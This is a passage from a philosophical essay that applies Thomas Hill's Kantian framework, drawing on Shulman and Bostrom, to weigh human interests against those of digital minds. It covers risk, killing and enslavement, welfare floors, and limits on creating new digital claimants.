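The strongest argument for taking from humans without limit concerns digital minds that would otherwise die. Mathers mentions an article arguing that contractualism demands as much help for others as utilitarianism does. He guesses that super-beneficiaries still couldn't claim everything we have, because they probably wouldn't face death or serious suffering without it. But Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead companies to erase obsolete minds very often. Suppose the clerk will lose four centuries of life unless it gets the electricity that runs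 an old man's dialysis machine. Its loss seems greater than his, even if we compare only the two of them.

The legislators could still refuse to cut him off. If whoever had longer to live always took priority, old people could keep their medicine only until a younger patient needed it, and humans would always lose out to a digital mind with centuries ahead of it. People could hardly make plans under that rule. The legislators would therefore try to provide for the clerk out of resources above the minimum. If those ran out, they would need a rule for sharing scarce resources, which might give each claimant some chance of help.

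Supporters and opponents of unlimited taking disagree about whether a greater gain is enough by itself to justify depriving someone of what she needs to live. Hill's account gives strong reasons to think it isn't. The case for unlimited taking is even weaker when the one who gains is a digital pet that would merely be happier.

### Ten billion humans and ten trillion digital minds

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 billion humans 10 units of well-being and gives each of 10 trillion digital minds 1 unit. Humans lose 100 billion units and digital minds gain 10 trillion, so the total rises by 9.9 trillion. A chooser with an equal chance of being anyone has one chance in 1,001 of being human, and her expected gain is (1,000 × 1 − 10) / 1,001, or about 0.989 units. The rule is therefore better by both measures. But if we compare individuals one at a time, each human's complaint against the rule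 is ten times as strong as any digital mind's complaint against doing without it, however many digital minds there are.

Hill's legislators would take the individual complaints seriously, but they would also consider how much people have before the loss. If humans fall from 100 units to 90, they may all stay above the secure minimum, and the legislators could accept that loss as they accept a tax. But humans who fall from 12 to 2 may lose what they need to live as autonomous persons.

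The legislators would also ask whether the digital minds could compensate the humans. If the units can be transferred like money, each digital mind can give up 0.01 of a unit, which raises 100 billion units and covers the humans' losses in full. The digital minds keep 99 per cent of their gain, so they could hardly justify refusing.

Paying the humans won't help if they lose something money can't replace, such as years of good health. The legislators then have to judge whether a thousand digital minds gaining 1 each can outweigh one human losing 10, or whether each gain is too small relative to the loss. They have more reason to refuse the tradeoff if the gain is extra pleasure for digital pets than if it helps digital lawgivers carry out their plans.

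If the stakes are reversed, so that each human loses 1 unit and the rule spares each digital mind a loss of 10, all three tests now favour the rule. The total rises by 99.99 trillion, the equal-chance chooser expects to gain about 9.989 units, and the digital minds have the strongest individual complaints. If a human loses 1 unit by waiting longer for deliveries and a digital mind loses 10 by suffering severe pain, the legislators have good reason to accept the rule for both clerks and pets. Hill gave his legislators an interest in avoiding such pain, and he thought a ban on torture covers animals too.

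Comparing individuals' losses can even require humans to give up more than adding up the losses would. To spare a single digital mind a loss of 10 units, 10 billion humans would each lose one, for a total of 10 billion. A maximizer would object unless there were more than a billion such minds. Refusing to add up losses therefore protects whoever has the most to lose, whether human or digital.

### Small risks for large benefits

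In the hostage cases Hill considered, nobody endangers bystanders merely to make others better off, so those cases give only limited help with risks that people impose to gain benefits. Yet people accept small risks for ordinary benefits. For example, few of us want to ban delivery lorries, even though they kill some pedestrians every year.

Suppose a new power station would let a million digital clerks run for decades longer. It would give each of the 100,000 people in the nearest town an extra one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an accident, so on average it would kill one resident every ten years. If the clerks help to run the town's hospital and trams, the residents can regard the station's risk much as they regard the risk from lorries. They could also expect the clerks to run some risks for them, though a clerk with a recent backup might lose only a few days in an accident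 that would kill a human. If engineers could build the station somewhere safer, the legislators would insist that they do so.

The station is harder to justify if the residents get nothing from the clerks. Supporters and opponents then disagree about whether a person must benefit from a practice before others may expose her to its risks. The legislators needn't require every project to benefit everyone, because they value other people's ends as well as their own. But they could not accept a rule that always put the danger in the same town and the benefits elsewhere.

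The legislators could accept small risks for the sake of digital lawgivers only if they also limited the total risk that anyone has to bear. A one-in-a-million chance of dying is trivial, but a person who faces 100,000 such risks has nearly a 10 per cent chance of dying from one of them. Digital minds that think thousands of times faster than humans might propose new projects very quickly, and even if there were a good case for each project, the risks could add up.

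People take some risks even for animals. A driver may brake for a dog even though this slightly raises the chance that the car behind will hit her and her passengers. The legislators could similarly allow a small risk to humans to stop severe suffering among digital pets. If the same risk had only made the pets' lives more enjoyable, the legislators would find it much harder to justify to a victim's family.

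### Killing and enslaving

Hill thought the bans on murder and slavery arguably hold without exception. If so, his legislators would never let anyone kill or enslave a human being to benefit digital minds, however large the benefit. Killing a person to make digital minds better off is similar to murder for profit, which Hill gave as an especially clear case.

The best argument for permitting limited human losses appeals to the dignity of digital minds: if they have the same standing as humans and outnumber them a thousand to one, human lives should give way. But Hill denied that two persons are worth twice as much as one, and the same denial applies to a thousand digital lawgivers. The disagreement is about whether anyone may weigh a person's standing against benefits at all. Sacrificing one human to save many clerks from a murderer would be a different matter, and Hill's hostage cases leave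 a similar question open about human victims.

The legislators would also have to decide what counts as slavery. Suppose a city requires all its engineers to spend two days a year repairing the computers that digital legislators run on. This resembles jury service, since the engineers keep their rights and help make the rule. But if the city assigned a few of them to the work for life and let others control where they lived, it would be enslaving them.

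The same ban protects the clerk. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. If the clerk is a legislator, the shipping company can't own it, or delete it to save electricity. Shareholders would lose money, and customers used to cheap shipping might too. Hill's account would therefore require humans to accept at least this limited loss, without anyone needing to calculate how much the clerk gains from its freedom.

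A digital pet has less protection. Hill's remarks about animals support forbidding its owner to torture it, but they don't settle whether she may switch it off painlessly. They also don't support killing or enslaving a human for its benefit.

### Who may create new claimants

If 10 billion humans would each lose 10 units under a rule and each digital mind would gain 1, the rule produces a net gain only if there are more than 100 billion digital minds. A company with 60 billion copies could therefore turn a net loss into a net gain by making another 41 billion. If enough beneficiaries can justify a loss, whoever makes the copies has some control over how much humans must give up.

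A guaranteed minimum has a similar weakness. Suppose a public fund has 12 trillion units to spend each month, a human needs 120 units, and a digital mind needs 1. Ten billion humans and 10 trillion digital minds together need 11.2 trillion units, so the fund can support them all. If the digital population doubles, the fund falls 9.2 trillion units short. Human populations usually take decades to double, which gives governments time to adjust. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net that includes digital minds would require limits on reproduction in the short run. Legislators would therefore have to decide who may create new claimants before they could promise anyone a minimum.

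To check whether such limits are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They think societies would probably restrict this, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond to cover the child's needs or issuing permits under a quota. If humans could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share her vote with her copies. Limits we would accept for humans with these powers may also be acceptable for digital minds. Hill's legislators could use the same test. A rule that nobody may create a dependant without providing for it applies to every kind of parent, and the clerk could endorse it too.

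Sharing votes is harder to reconcile with Hill's account. Once a copy of the clerk has spent ten years on its own projects, it could reasonably complain about counting as half a citizen. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them. But the copies broke no law, and on Hill's view nobody has to earn moral standing. The legislators should put the burden on the maker wherever they can, through fines or the bond. If somebody were about to win an election with a billion new voters, the legislators might delay the copies' votes, but that would not justify leaving the copies without a minimum or denying them a vote forever.

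A maker can also control how much each mind stands to lose. Someone could build a single mind that suffers terribly unless it gets a whole city's electricity, and it would have a stronger complaint than any household. The legislators could not ignore its suffering, since it didn't choose its needs. But they could forbid people to build such minds, and require anyone who did so to be the first to pay for its care. Bostrom and Shulman think creators have a duty to consider the welfare of the AIs they make, and that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population.

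A maker might instead build minds that are content with very little. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds that would reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They think this may be less objectionable than engineering a child's desires, since programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences and might do so without causing inner conflict. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent doesn't reliably protect minds designed to consent. An unusually compliant mind could make enough copies of itself to form an enormous exploited underclass. Hill's legislators ask what a person could accept while properly valuing her own humanity, so a company can't make servitude permissible by building a mind that requests it.

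The legislators could also consider banning the creation of super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have moral reason to oppose creating beings with greater status, power and potential for well-being than ours. Hill required a practice to be justifiable to everyone it affects, and a mind that is never created cannot demand a justification. A ban therefore seems easier to defend than neglecting digital minds that already exist. It would still need a good reason, because it would restrict people who want to create such minds and because Hill thought Kantian values include hope for future generations.

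A ban on creating digital minds cannot settle what people owe to those that already exist. If a company breaks the law and creates a billion digital clerks overnight, the legislators can punish the company, but they also have to accommodate a billion new members.
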